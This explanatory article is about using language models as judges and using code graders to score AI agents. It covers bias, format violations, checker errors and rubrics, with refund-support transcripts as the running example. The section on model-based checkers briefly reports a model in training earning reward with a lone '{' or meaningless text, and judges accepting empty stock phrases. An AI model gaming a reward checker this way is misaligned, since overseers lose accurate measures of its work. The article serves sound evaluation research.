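# Language models as judges and referees in AI evaluation: when they can replace supervised scoring, and how their bias is controlled

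## What an automated judge is and what it would replace

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system a task and scores its output. For a long time, the score came either from people or from a program that compared the output with an answer fixed in advance. Since 2023, evaluators have also used another language model, which reads the output together with written instructions and returns a verdict, such as a pass or fail, a mark from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model) and call the scoring model a judge. A judge can read free text, as a person can, and costs almost as little to run as a program. It is less clear whether its verdicts deserve the trust that people place in a human rater or an answer key, and the answer depends a good deal on which of the two it replaces.

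### A thousand refund conversations

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent on its support line and has 1,000 transcripts of conversations in which customers asked for refunds. The agent can look up the refund policy, verify a customer's identity and issue a payment. The retailer wants to know how often the agent handles these requests correctly.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works through nearly the same case. Some of its checks use the record to confirm that the ticket is closed, the refund went through, the amount stayed under a limit and the agent ran the identity check. Others require reading the conversation to judge whether the agent showed empathy for a frustrated customer, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up.

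The retailer could hire people to read the transcripts. They would need training, a rubric (a written list of criteria), a few practice rounds to settle how to apply it and, above all, time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), annotators scored 242 retail and telecom conversations. Of the 120 retail conversations, 98 were about returns, exchanges, modifications or cancellations. An annotator scored 10 to 15 conversations a day, at roughly 24 to 36 minutes each, because the work included comparing each conversation with an ideal version and tracing every speech-recognition error. At that pace, reading 1,000 transcripts once would take 400 to 600 hours.

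Lighter scoring is faster. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) estimates 6 to 8 minutes per rater for a five-minute support call, or about 35 hours for 100 calls with three raters each. At that rate, the retailer's thousand calls would take about 350 hours. The retailer pays for raters who can follow sarcasm and may spot a bad outcome that no rubric covers, but they won't always agree. Even after the study's three raters were calibrated together, two of them differed by 1.11 points on a five-point scale in their average mark for clarity of speech.

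A signal-based grader is a program that compares output with a fixed signal, such as an answer key, a unit test or the state of a database. For refunds, a few lines of code can look up each order and check that a payment of the right amount exists. Once written, the check runs on a thousand cases in moments and gives the same result every time. Most of the work comes earlier, when someone has to establish the right outcome for each case. The program also checks only what its writer specified. Anthropic cites a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the answer key had 96.124991 followed by more digits. Similarly, a check of refund payments doesn't measure whether the customer was treated tactfully.

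A judge needs the transcript, a prompt that sets out the criteria, and access to a model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists the April 2026 prices of 21 models used as judges, which range from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a transcript and its instructions run to 3,000 tokens, one pass over all 1,000 conversations costs between 45 cents and $15. This excludes the human work of checking whether the judge scores well.

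Unlike the database check, the judge can distinguish a kind refusal from a curt one, but it has only the text in its prompt. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a judge given only the refund transcript cannot verify that any money moved. The guide recommends using code where possible, a model where code is not enough, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

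### Judges and referees

A judge, in the sense used so far, scores finished output. A referee is a language model that makes rulings during an interaction, so its decisions change what happens next.

In the tabletop role-playing horror game *Call of Cthulhu*, players describe in ordinary speech what their characters do, and a game master decides whether the action simply succeeds or needs a dice roll. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave that decision to language models, one ruling at a time, and tested whether they still called for a roll when a player described a risky action with great confidence or spurious logic. A model does a more routine refereeing job in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), an experiment in which several model agents talk in a shared environment. A small model reads each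 utterance and records whether it addresses the other agents and in what tone, and the software uses that record to route the interaction.

In the refund case, a referee might rule during a simulated call on whether the customer's answers satisfy the identity check. If it wrongly accepts them, the agent pays a stranger and the conversation continues when it should have ended. If a judge makes the same mistake after the call, it spoils one score, and the retailer can score the transcript again later with a better model.

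### From word overlap to MT-Bench

Researchers scored free text automatically before any model could judge it. For translations and summaries, they counted words that matched a reference text. BLEU, introduced in 2002, calculates the share of word sequences in a system's output that also occur in the reference, for each length from one to four words. It combines these shares into a geometric mean and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, does something similar for summaries; one version measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

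Both measures assume that good answers resemble each other in wording. If the reference is "We have issued the refund to your card", the reply "We have not issued the refund to your card" contradicts it but contains all eight of its words. "Your money will be back by Friday" means roughly the same thing as the reference but shares only one word with it.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed that word-overlap scores work badly for conversation. Developers had usually scored dialogue systems with what the paper calls supervised signals, such as task completion tests or user satisfaction ratings. (Supervised scoring here covers any score that relies on something people fixed or supplied, including answer keys and human ratings.) Those signals were expensive to collect for open-ended chat, so researchers had borrowed word-overlap scores from machine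 translation. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while the system's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. The system's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, and on technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, none had a detectable correlation. When Liu and colleagues split their human raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

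By 2023 language models were good enough to try as judges, and several groups had done so. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of the practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra. They collected answers from six models and asked both GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better, a method called pairwise judging. They also tried pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer on its own. In the pairwise comparisons of answers to the first part, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that judges reach over 80 percent agreement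 with human preferences. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66 and 63 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

Zheng and colleagues also named most of the weaknesses that researchers have studied since. They described position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers. They suspected that judges also favour their own output, which is now usually called self-preference, but had too little data to establish it. GPT-4 was also poor at marking mathematics, and with the standard prompt it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, and the later sections on agreement and bias cover how far these findings hold for current judges.

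### How a judge can be wrong

Suppose careful expert review establishes that the agent handled 800 of the 1,000 refund conversations well and 200 badly. The judge passes 760 of the 800 good ones and fails 140 of the 200 bad ones. Its sensitivity, the share of good outputs it accepts, is 95 percent. Its specificity, the share of bad outputs it rejects, is 70 percent. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 90 percent would hide this difference, which matters when a bad conversation means that a customer lost money. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues separate False Passes, which let through actions that needed a roll, from False Checks, which require a roll for harmless actions.

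This judge gives a pass rate of 82 percent (the 760 good conversations it passed, plus 60 bad ones it wrongly passed), which is close to the true 80 percent only by luck. If the same judge scores a worse agent, one that handles only 500 of 1,000 conversations well, it passes 475 good conversations and 150 bad ones. Its estimate is then 62.5 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent.

Reliability means giving the same verdict each time. If the judge goes through the 1,000 transcripts twice and gives the same verdict on 970 of them, its reliability in the simplest sense is 97 percent. Validity means measuring what the evaluation is for. A judge that passed every transcript containing an apology would repeat itself 100 percent of the time, even if 400 of its 1,000 verdicts were wrong about how the agent had handled the refund. Norman and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Qwen 3 8B,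 a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition. Yet when they showed it pairs of answers in both orders, one of the two positions won about 69 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if position had no effect.

Bias is error that leans one way, while random error scatters. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 refund conversations, of which 800 are good. If it wrongly fails 50 good conversations and wrongly passes 50 bad ones, a hundred verdicts are wrong but the pass rate is still 80 percent. If all hundred mistakes are bad conversations that it passed, the pass rate is 90 percent. Scoring another 100,000 similar transcripts would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80.

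Singh and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with human scorers on retail and telecom conversations, and the differences look much more like bias than scatter. Both judges stayed fairly close to the human scores on whether the agent wasted turns, but they gave about twice the human score for the customer's experience, in both industries and under all three configurations of the agent. They also gave higher scores than people did for whether the agent reached the goal after a speech-recognition error, and they recorded fewer safety events. These comparisons use averages over whole sets of conversations, so they don't show how often individual verdicts matched.

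### Two meanings of "replace"

Replacing supervised scoring can mean replacing human raters. Since human raters disagree with one another, a sensible test is whether the judge agrees with a rater about as well as another rater would. Sayyad and colleagues applied this test to Gemini 2.5 Flash, treating it as a candidate fourth rater on each of eight qualities of a support call. On five of the eight, the model's rank correlation with the human raters was within 0.07 of their correlation with one another. This is weak evidence that the model can replace a rater, because the humans' own correlations on those five qualities ranged from 0.01 to 0.17, and such low agreement is not hard to match.

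A judge faces a stricter test when the reference labels come from an expert. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares a GPT-4o judge and ordinary annotators with an expert auditor on 522 customer-support cases. The auditor decided whether a model-written summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the agent had committed to and stayed true to the conversation. The annotators had three passes and a majority vote, but the judge matched the auditor's labels better on almost every metric and worked about 15 times faster. It could have replaced the annotators, but the auditor's labels were still needed to establish that.

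People may also be asking whether a judge can replace a fixed answer key or test. Agreement with human taste doesn't matter for that question, because the outcome is a matter of fact, such as whether a customer got the money. A judge can match human preferences well and still be much worse at identifying correct answers, as the raw agreement rates in Norman and colleagues show (before any correction for agreement by chance). On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preference, all 21 judges matched the label 79 to 85 percent of the time with ties left out, which is little changed from 2023. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same judges ranged from 65 to 96 percent. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 84 on MT-Bench and 66 on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85 and 96, so a team that validated both only against human preferences would have missed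 the large difference in how well they identify correct answers.

A language model judge adds little when checking the refund payment itself. Given only the transcript, it can't verify the payment. If the payment record is added to its prompt, it can make the comparison, but it costs more than a line of code that does the same thing exactly, and it sometimes makes mistakes. A judge is worth using in place of an answer key only when the key is missing or too expensive to write.

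## Scoring by code: format violations and mixed tasks

A program can check a refund easily because the payment record holds the amount as a number in its own field. Most of what a language model produces is running text, so a signal-based grader first has to extract the answer from the reply. It then usually normalises the answer (rewrites it in a standard form), compares it with the signal, and combines the results across tasks. Each of these four steps can fail a model that solved the task, and some can pass a model that didn't.

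### From a reply to a score

Take a word problem whose answer key has 1250. A model works through it correctly and ends with "So the warehouse ships **1,250** boxes."

To make answers easier to extract, evaluators tell models to finish with a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer: 1250", and search for it with a regular expression (a text pattern). If the phrase is missing, the program finds no answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3 70B failed to use the required ending on more than 60 percent of the open-form maths problems. The researchers then compared the pattern-based scores with labels from a large model, which matched human annotators 97.5 percent of the time. Against these labels, Llama's maths score was 30.4 points too low, and 29 of those points came from replies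 that the program could not parse.

An extractor may also return the wrong number. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a script for scoring maths problems in several languages. The script takes the last number after a fixed phrase, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the script would turn "1.000", meaning one thousand, into 1.

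Normalisation is meant to remove differences that don't matter, such as the comma and the bold type in "**1,250**". In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four common maths checkers on reference answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their value, so any rejection was the checker's error. Over 307,420 verdicts, the strictest checker accepted 53.8 percent of these answers and the most tolerant accepted 95.2 percent. Switching checkers could therefore raise a model's score substantially without any change to the model. *TinyV* (2025) finds that language differences are the most common cause of wrong rejections, especially where the reference answer or the reply contains ordinary words.

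The comparison can be too strict or too loose. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 45° as the answer to a question about an angle because the key has π/4. Xin found a numeric check that was too loose for large numbers. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, but rejected every such answer when the correct number was smaller. A relative tolerance behaves this way. With a tolerance of 0.01 percent, 10,001 matches 10,000, but 101 doesn't match 100.

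The reference solutions and tests used to score code may be wrong or incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The more common error in unit tests is to pass incorrect code. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9 percent.

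An overall score depends on how the program combines the results. An agent that solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 5 of 10 hard ones scores 86 percent if the program pools the tasks and 70 percent if it averages the two rates. When a suite mixes task types, errors in each type's checker also affect the average. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that pattern-based scoring left the multiple-choice score of Google's Gemma 3 27B almost unchanged, but lowered its maths score by 10.8 points and its score for answering from a passage by 28.7. On the passage questions, the model nearly always used the required ending, but its answers were too wordy for ROUGE, the word-overlap measure used to score them. This model's overall score would therefore vary greatly with the number of passage questions in the suite.

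### Where code is the better scorer

Code is the better scorer when the task specifies the outcome exactly and a program can read the output as is. Examples include invoice totals, database records and programs with thorough tests. A code grader gives the same output the same verdict every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is unaffected by confident wording.

Formal proof is the clearest case of scoring by code. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, an author states a theorem and writes a proof in which every step follows a fixed rule. A judge could only give an opinion about the proof, but a small program called the kernel checks every step, even if the proof is inelegant, ten thousand lines long or impossible for anyone to follow.

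The kernel checks only the formal statement, which somebody had to translate from the original problem. It can't check the translation, because that requires reading both versions and comparing what they mean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and raised 4,833 findings, of which it certified 398 mechanically. Some theorems were false as stated. Others were vacuous, meaning that their assumptions can never all be true, as in "if a number is greater than 3 and less than 2, it is prime", which anyone can prove in Lean. False statements lower a model's score because nobody can prove them, and vacuous ones raise it.

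### A ranking that depends on the format

A format violation is output that doesn't follow the required format, whether or not its content is correct. Strict scoring fails every violation, while lenient scoring ignores the format and grades only the content.

Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 tasks but breaks the format in 20 percent of its replies, while model B solves 62 and breaks it in 2 percent. Under lenient scoring, A leads by 8 points. If the violations fall evenly on right and wrong answers, strict scoring leaves A with 56 solutions (80 percent of 70) and B with about 61 (98 percent of 62), so B leads by about 5 points.

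| | Right, format kept | Right, format broken | Wrong, format kept | Wrong, format broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| Model B | 61 | 1 | 37 | 1 |

The even spread is an assumption. A's strict score could range from 50, if all 20 violations fell on right answers, to 70, if they all fell on wrong ones. The solving rate and violation rate alone don't determine the strict score, so an evaluator also needs the count in the second column.

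*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, reports such a flip between Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemma ranked higher under pattern-based scoring, but human graders and a model judge both put Qwen ahead. Across the multiple-choice tests of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the same Qwen model dropped 18 places out of 36. Only half a point of its 23.8-point loss came from replies that the program couldn't parse. The rest came from the comparison step, which required an exact match and so would reject, for example, the right letter followed by the text of the option.

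Better answer extraction doesn't always change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts a failed extraction as a wrong answer, arguing that the failure partly reflects how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Improving the extraction of Korean answers and rescoring everything hardly changed the rankings. The paper also examines 160 of the remaining failures and finds no valid final answer in them. An evaluator can check whether extraction affects the rankings on a particular benchmark by scoring the saved replies with both the original and the improved extraction, without rerunning the models.

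Format is part of the skill being tested when another program has to read the output. If the refund agent sends the payment system an instruction with the right amount in the wrong field, the customer gets no money. But when the evaluation is meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, format differences that a human reader wouldn't notice interfere with the measurement. The EuroLLM report takes this view of bold and italic type, and would leave formatting to tests designed for it.

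It also matters whether the instructions state the format rule. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) describes 321 agent tasks on Indian payments, taxes, forms, travel and customer support, all scored by code. The instructions for the payment tasks didn't mention that the answer had to be a flat list of fields. Some models grouped the fields under a label, and the grader, which read only the top level, recorded them as missing. When Bathla accepted one level of grouping, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 26 to 32 correct out of 50, and no other model's score changed. In a separate test on payments that failed after the money had left the account, Haiku scored 0 of 75, while a small model that Bathla had trained on such tasks scored 73. Haiku had used the grouped layout in 74 of its 75 answers. Many of those answers had other faults, and Bathla didn't regrade them, so it is unclear how much of the gap is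 due to layout.

Developers can see what to fix when content and format are reported separately. Navital Gym allows an agent one retry to repair a badly formatted answer, and reports scores with and without the retry. On trip planning, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92.7 percent of tasks with the retry and 67.3 percent without it. Haiku solved 34.5 percent with it and 32.7 percent without it. Opus could plan the trips but often needed the retry to format its answer correctly, whereas Haiku mostly couldn't plan them.

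It also matters how much of a reply a single format violation invalidates. In *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026), a model decides at each step which of several planned actions should still go ahead, and replies in JSON, a structured text format. The strict mode throws out the whole step if the reply has any defect. The lenient mode keeps the first well-formed decision for each action and logs the defect alongside it. If a reply covers five actions and repeats one of them, strict scoring discards all five usable decisions, while lenient scoring keeps them. Abouzahra reports the lenient results and keeps the defects visible.

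### Games completed and quality of play

The benchmark clembench has built this separation into its scoring since 2023. It evaluates language models by having them play word games, each run by a program called the game master. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) shows a round of Taboo, in which one player describes a word, here "ugly", without using it or certain related words, and the other guesses it. The game master instructs the first player to begin with "CLUE:" and the second to begin with "GUESS:" and give a single word. It passes the first player's clue to the second, whose first guess is "eyesore", so the game master prompts the first player for another clue.

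*Clembench* (2023) counts an episode as aborted when a player breaks the rules of the game, for example by giving a reply that the game master can't parse. Some games allow the player another try first. For each game, the benchmark reports the percentage of episodes played to the end and a quality score from 0 to 100 for those episodes only. If a player guesses the word but forgets the required prefix, the episode lowers the percentage played and doesn't affect the quality score.

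To produce a single ranking, the benchmark averages percent played and quality separately across all games, then multiplies the two averages. If model A's 100 tasks were one game, it would have 80 percent played and a quality of 70, which gives 56, its strict score. With several games, the order of operations matters. A model that completes every episode of one game with quality 20, and a fifth of the episodes of another with quality 100, averages 60 on both measures and scores 36. Multiplying within each game first and then averaging would give 20.

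In a small trial reported in *clembench-2024* (2024), human players completed every game, with quality scores from 72 in Wordle, where the player has to find a hidden five-letter word, to 100 in a game of picking out the right picture. Models can complete games without playing them well. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) follows a small model through several stages of training. At an early stage it completed two thirds of its Wordle episodes with a quality of 0. Training aimed at Wordle eventually raised completion to 100 percent, but quality was still 0, so a strict score would have been 0 before and after. There were only a few episodes per game, but the model had plainly learned the form of a Wordle guess without learning to play.

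The quality score covers only completed episodes, so a model that tends to break the rules in hard episodes is scored on the easier ones and looks better than it is. The completion rate should therefore always appear beside the quality score.

### A forty-point gain that did not exist

In these examples a format rule lowered a model's score. A grader can also favour one side of a comparison without anyone intending it. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) found this in their own experiment in *ASCEND*. ASCEND is a system that lets an AI agent run scientific computations on shared clusters. To use a cluster, a researcher submits a job, which describes what to run, on which machines, for how long and where to put the results. The experiment tested whether ASCEND's tools helped an agent write correct submissions that complied with the cluster's policies.

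The experiment compared three approaches on five sets of requirements. In the first, an agent used ASCEND and wrote each job as a structured specification. In the second, a general coding agent with the same model and documentation wrote ordinary shell scripts. The third, included as a lower bound, was a fixed script that couldn't diagnose or adapt. Both agents attempted each set twice, for ten submissions apiece, and a program graded the files without running them.

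The first version of the grader gave ASCEND 10 out of 10 and the general agent 6 out of 10. The authors then examined the failures and made five corrections to the grader, each for a fault that had penalised shell scripts but not structured specifications. A specification states a file path as a literal string, while a script may store part of the path in a variable. Both send the results to the same folder, but a program that looks for the literal path finds it only in the specification.

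Once the grader could resolve variables within each file, the authors rescored the saved submissions. Four moved from fail to pass, which gave both agents 10 out of 10. The authors write that if they had reported the first scores, the paper "would have claimed a forty-point improvement that does not exist". The fixed script passed 1 of 5 and failed on exactly the faults the authors had planted, so the corrected grader had not simply become lenient.

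They then tested the grader on submissions already known to be good or bad. It rejected all 11 bad ones and accepted 5 of the 6 good ones. The sixth had a README file that described forbidden actions in order to warn against them, and the grader treated the warning as a command. They also point out that they had corrected the grader while looking at the outputs it was to score, so it may fit those outputs too closely and needs testing on a fresh set before anyone treats it as unbiased. Ten submissions per arm are enough to show that the original advantage came from the grader, but too few to show that the two agents are equally good.

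The first result didn't look suspicious, and the researchers might have hoped for it. They could correct it because they had kept the submissions. An evaluator comparing two systems that write in different formats can check for the same fault by reading the failed submissions from both and asking whether a person would have failed them.

### Agents that should pass and agents that should fail

Testing a grader before any real model runs is safer. In Navital Gym, Bathla does this with scripted agents whose scores are known in advance. In each environment, an agent that follows the reference solution should get full marks. If it doesn't, the grader is rejecting correct work. Three other agents read nothing. One submits an empty answer, one always refuses and one always gives the most common answer. None should solve more than 25 percent of the tasks. On the 50 payment tasks, they solved 0,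 0 and 2.

On the public set of tax tasks, a different scripted agent, which reads all the documents but deliberately makes two slips, scored 80 percent. The grader may have marked every answer correctly, since the set may contain too few tasks in which those slips change the result. Either way, Haiku's score of 84 percent (42 of the 50 tasks) is weak evidence of competence, because a deliberately careless program gets 80. According to the project's notes, only the private test sets pass this check.

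Bathla also published results from before and after the project corrected its graders and tasks. Opus rose from 264 to 315 of 321 tasks and Haiku from 177 to 205, so the gap between them grew from 87 tasks to 110. The stronger model had lost more to the errors, as expected, since a faulty grader can only take away points that a model has earned.

Planting defects in correct work is a finer test of a grader. Liu, Herath and Petersen took a heat-flow calculation that their grader accepted and made ten broken versions of it. The grader at first caught six. Three of the four misses came from mistakes in how they had planted the defects. The fourth exposed a real gap in the grader that a trial on correct work alone would have missed. That version had silently switched to less precise arithmetic, and the grader had loosened its tolerance to match.

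Scripted agents also show when a measure is too narrow. In NAQD Env, an agent that declines every action commits no safety violations but matches the reference decisions in none of 30 scenarios. A grader that counted only violations would give it a perfect score. Checks of the final database can also miss failures. Bathla cites a study of banking agents in which, for every model, between 6.5 and 12 percent of sessions passed a check of the final records even though the assistant had skipped a required step or made a change nobody had requested.

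### Right answers that the key lacks

An answer key can be complete for a maths problem, which usually has one answer, but for an open task it contains only a sample of good answers that people wrote down. An agent may therefore give a good answer that isn't in the key.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) deals with this in software design. Its 58 tasks come from public design proposals for large projects such as Linux and Python. An agent receives the original proposal and has to list its flaws and suggest revisions. The answer key has 1,726 criteria, taken from expert reviewers' comments when the proposals were first discussed. One proposal, for example, was meant to stop two groups of programs from each taking half of a cluster's processors and waiting forever for the rest, but the reviewers noticed that this could still happen.

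An agent earns credit for naming a flaw that the reviewers also named. If it names one that they didn't, the agent may be wrong or the experts may have missed it. The answer key doesn't show which, so the benchmark gives neither credit nor penalty. To discourage agents from listing every flaw they can think of, it deducts credit for a point that contradicts what the experts agreed on. Each criterion therefore scores 1, 0 or −1, and the important ones carry more weight. If three criteria have weights 2, 1 and 3, an agent that satisfies only the first and third scores 5/6, or 0.83. If it also contradicts the second, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. For xAI's Grok 4.6 at high effort, these deductions lowered the overall score from 0.304 to 0.223.

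Wording varies too much for code to match the points with the criteria, so three language models each do it three times, and the benchmark uses the median verdict. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6 percent of the criteria in a sample, and a single model verdict agreed with a reviewer 89.9 percent of the time, so the models do the matching about as well as a person.

The remaining limit is that the answer key includes only the points the expert reviewers raised. An agent that finds six of those points and adds four sound new ones gets the same score as an agent that finds the same six and adds four pieces of harmless nonsense. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. That score measures how much of the experts' review it reproduced, and probably understates how useful its review would have been to the people who wrote the proposal.

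### Letting a model make the comparison

Model-based answer checking falls between a fixed rule and a judge with no key. A language model receives the key and decides only whether the reply is equivalent to it. Huang and colleagues tested rule-based and model-based checkers on one strong open model's answers to problems from four maths datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels and agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The table shows the error rates on the easiest and hardest datasets for a widely used rule-based checker from Hugging Face and for three small models.

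| Checker | Right answers rejected: MATH | Right answers rejected: Skywork-OR1 | Accepted answers that were wrong: MATH | Accepted answers that were wrong: Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules | 4.9% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general model | 4.6% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, general model | 22.0% | 27.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| general-verifier 1.5B, trained to check answers | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

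The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they did reject right ones. Replacing them with a general model of this size either didn't help or made the results worse. The model trained for the task cut wrong rejections by about two thirds but wrongly accepted a few more answers. It did even better when it saw only the answers that the rules had rejected. On science questions, where answers include units and words, three rule-based checkers rejected between 42 and 65 percent of the right answers.

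Gupta and Joshi cite a study that is much less favourable to models. On 500 problems from MATH, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Part of the contrast with Huang and colleagues arises because the percentages have different denominators. Given 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a checker with the model's error rates would accept about 67 right and 7 wrong, so only 9 percent of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, would be 66 percent, and this figure matters more when most of the answers are wrong.

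A comparison in *General-Reasoner* (2025) is easy to misread for a related reason. The model-based checker agreed with Google's Gemini on 78.7 percent of a sample of answers, and the rule-based checker on only 22.2 percent. But the sample included only answers that Gemini had judged correct, so a checker that accepted every answer would have scored 100 percent.

Larger models do better than the small ones in the table. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 labelled 93.6 percent of MATH answers correctly, against 73.3 percent for pattern matching. On the 2025 AIME, a competition in which every answer is a whole number, the figures were 93.5 and 91.6 percent. The reference labels came from another language model, which may slightly inflate Qwen's score. Even so, a model helps most when answers can take many forms, and a team whose answers are all whole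 numbers has little reason to pay to run one.

Text in the reply can also sway a model-based checker, a risk that rule-based checkers don't have. Developers use model-based checkers to reward models during training, and Huang and colleagues found that a model in training learned to earn the reward with a single "{" or a long run of meaningless text. A rule-based checker would reject "{" because it contains no number. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3 70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases, with no answer, 80.6 percent of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6 percent of the time.

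## Instructing the judge: criteria, human guidance and the form of the verdict

Without an answer key, a judge relies only on its prompt and its training. The evaluator's program fills a template with the output, the instructions and any supporting material, sends it to the judge as one request, and reads the verdict from the reply. The same output can get a different score if any other part of this process changes.

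### What the judge sees

*TrustJudge* (2025) prints a typical template for pairwise judging. The template contains a question and two answers, and lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict in square brackets as A, B or, for a tie, C.

The template is general enough to fit almost any question, but it doesn't specify whether a short, accurate answer beats a detailed one with a mistake. The judge has to decide, and may decide differently from one pair to the next. The template also contains no facts, such as the terms of a refund policy, so a judge using it to assess a refund transcript can't check whether the agent quoted the policy correctly.

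*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much background facts and reference answers help a judge. On 500 test pairs, a judge with neither reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.645, where guessing gives 0.5. It reached 0.852 with the facts and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Part of the gain with the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference and is easy to accept.

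The retailer should therefore put the refund policy and the payment record into the prompt next to the transcript. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) takes this approach to test a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. Its judge receives the same policy passages as the chatbot and checks whether they support the chatbot's answer.

### A rubric for one refund

A judge can't check a vague criterion such as "handled well" until someone defines it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows how to do this for a customer-support chatbot. "Accurate" might become three requirements: the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the chatbot declines to answer when the sources are insufficient.

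Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and gives the order number. The agent asks the customer to confirm the order number and postcode. It then apologises for the lid and says that it has refunded £38 to the customer's card and that the money will arrive tomorrow, although the retailer's policy says three to five working days. Code has already confirmed the payment and the identity check, so the rubric covers only what requires reading the conversation.

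| Criterion | Pass condition | Verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and destination | The agent states how much it refunded and where the money went. | Pass: £38, to the card |
| Policy | Everything the agent says about refunds agrees with the policy in the prompt. | Fail: the policy gives three to five working days, not "tomorrow" |
| Acknowledgement | The agent refers to the customer's own problem and doesn't just apologise in general. | Pass: it mentions the cracked lid |
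| No repetition | The agent doesn't ask for information that the customer has already given. | Unclear: it asked the customer to confirm the order number |

If every criterion has to pass, the conversation fails because of the wrong date. A judge that gave a single mark from 0 to 5 might well have chosen 4, and the retailer would have to read the explanation to find out that the customer will expect the money before it arrives. Before anyone uses the fourth criterion on 1,000 transcripts, it needs another sentence saying whether a request to confirm a number counts as repetition, which only the retailer can decide.

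### Winners, marks and lists of verdicts

Pairwise judging suits a choice between two versions of an agent. Commey notes that human raters often agree more when they compare two responses than when they give absolute marks, because the task is simpler. Models also have difficulty with absolute marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses without a reference. The ratings varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses look good on their own. Showing two responses together can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in their separate marks.

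A win in a pairwise comparison shows only that one answer is better than the other. If both versions of the refund agent wrongly promise the money tomorrow, the judge can still pick a winner, but the retailer doesn't learn how often customers get the wrong date. Pairwise judging also requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows. Comparing ten agents with one another takes 45 comparisons per task, while pointwise judging takes ten marks.

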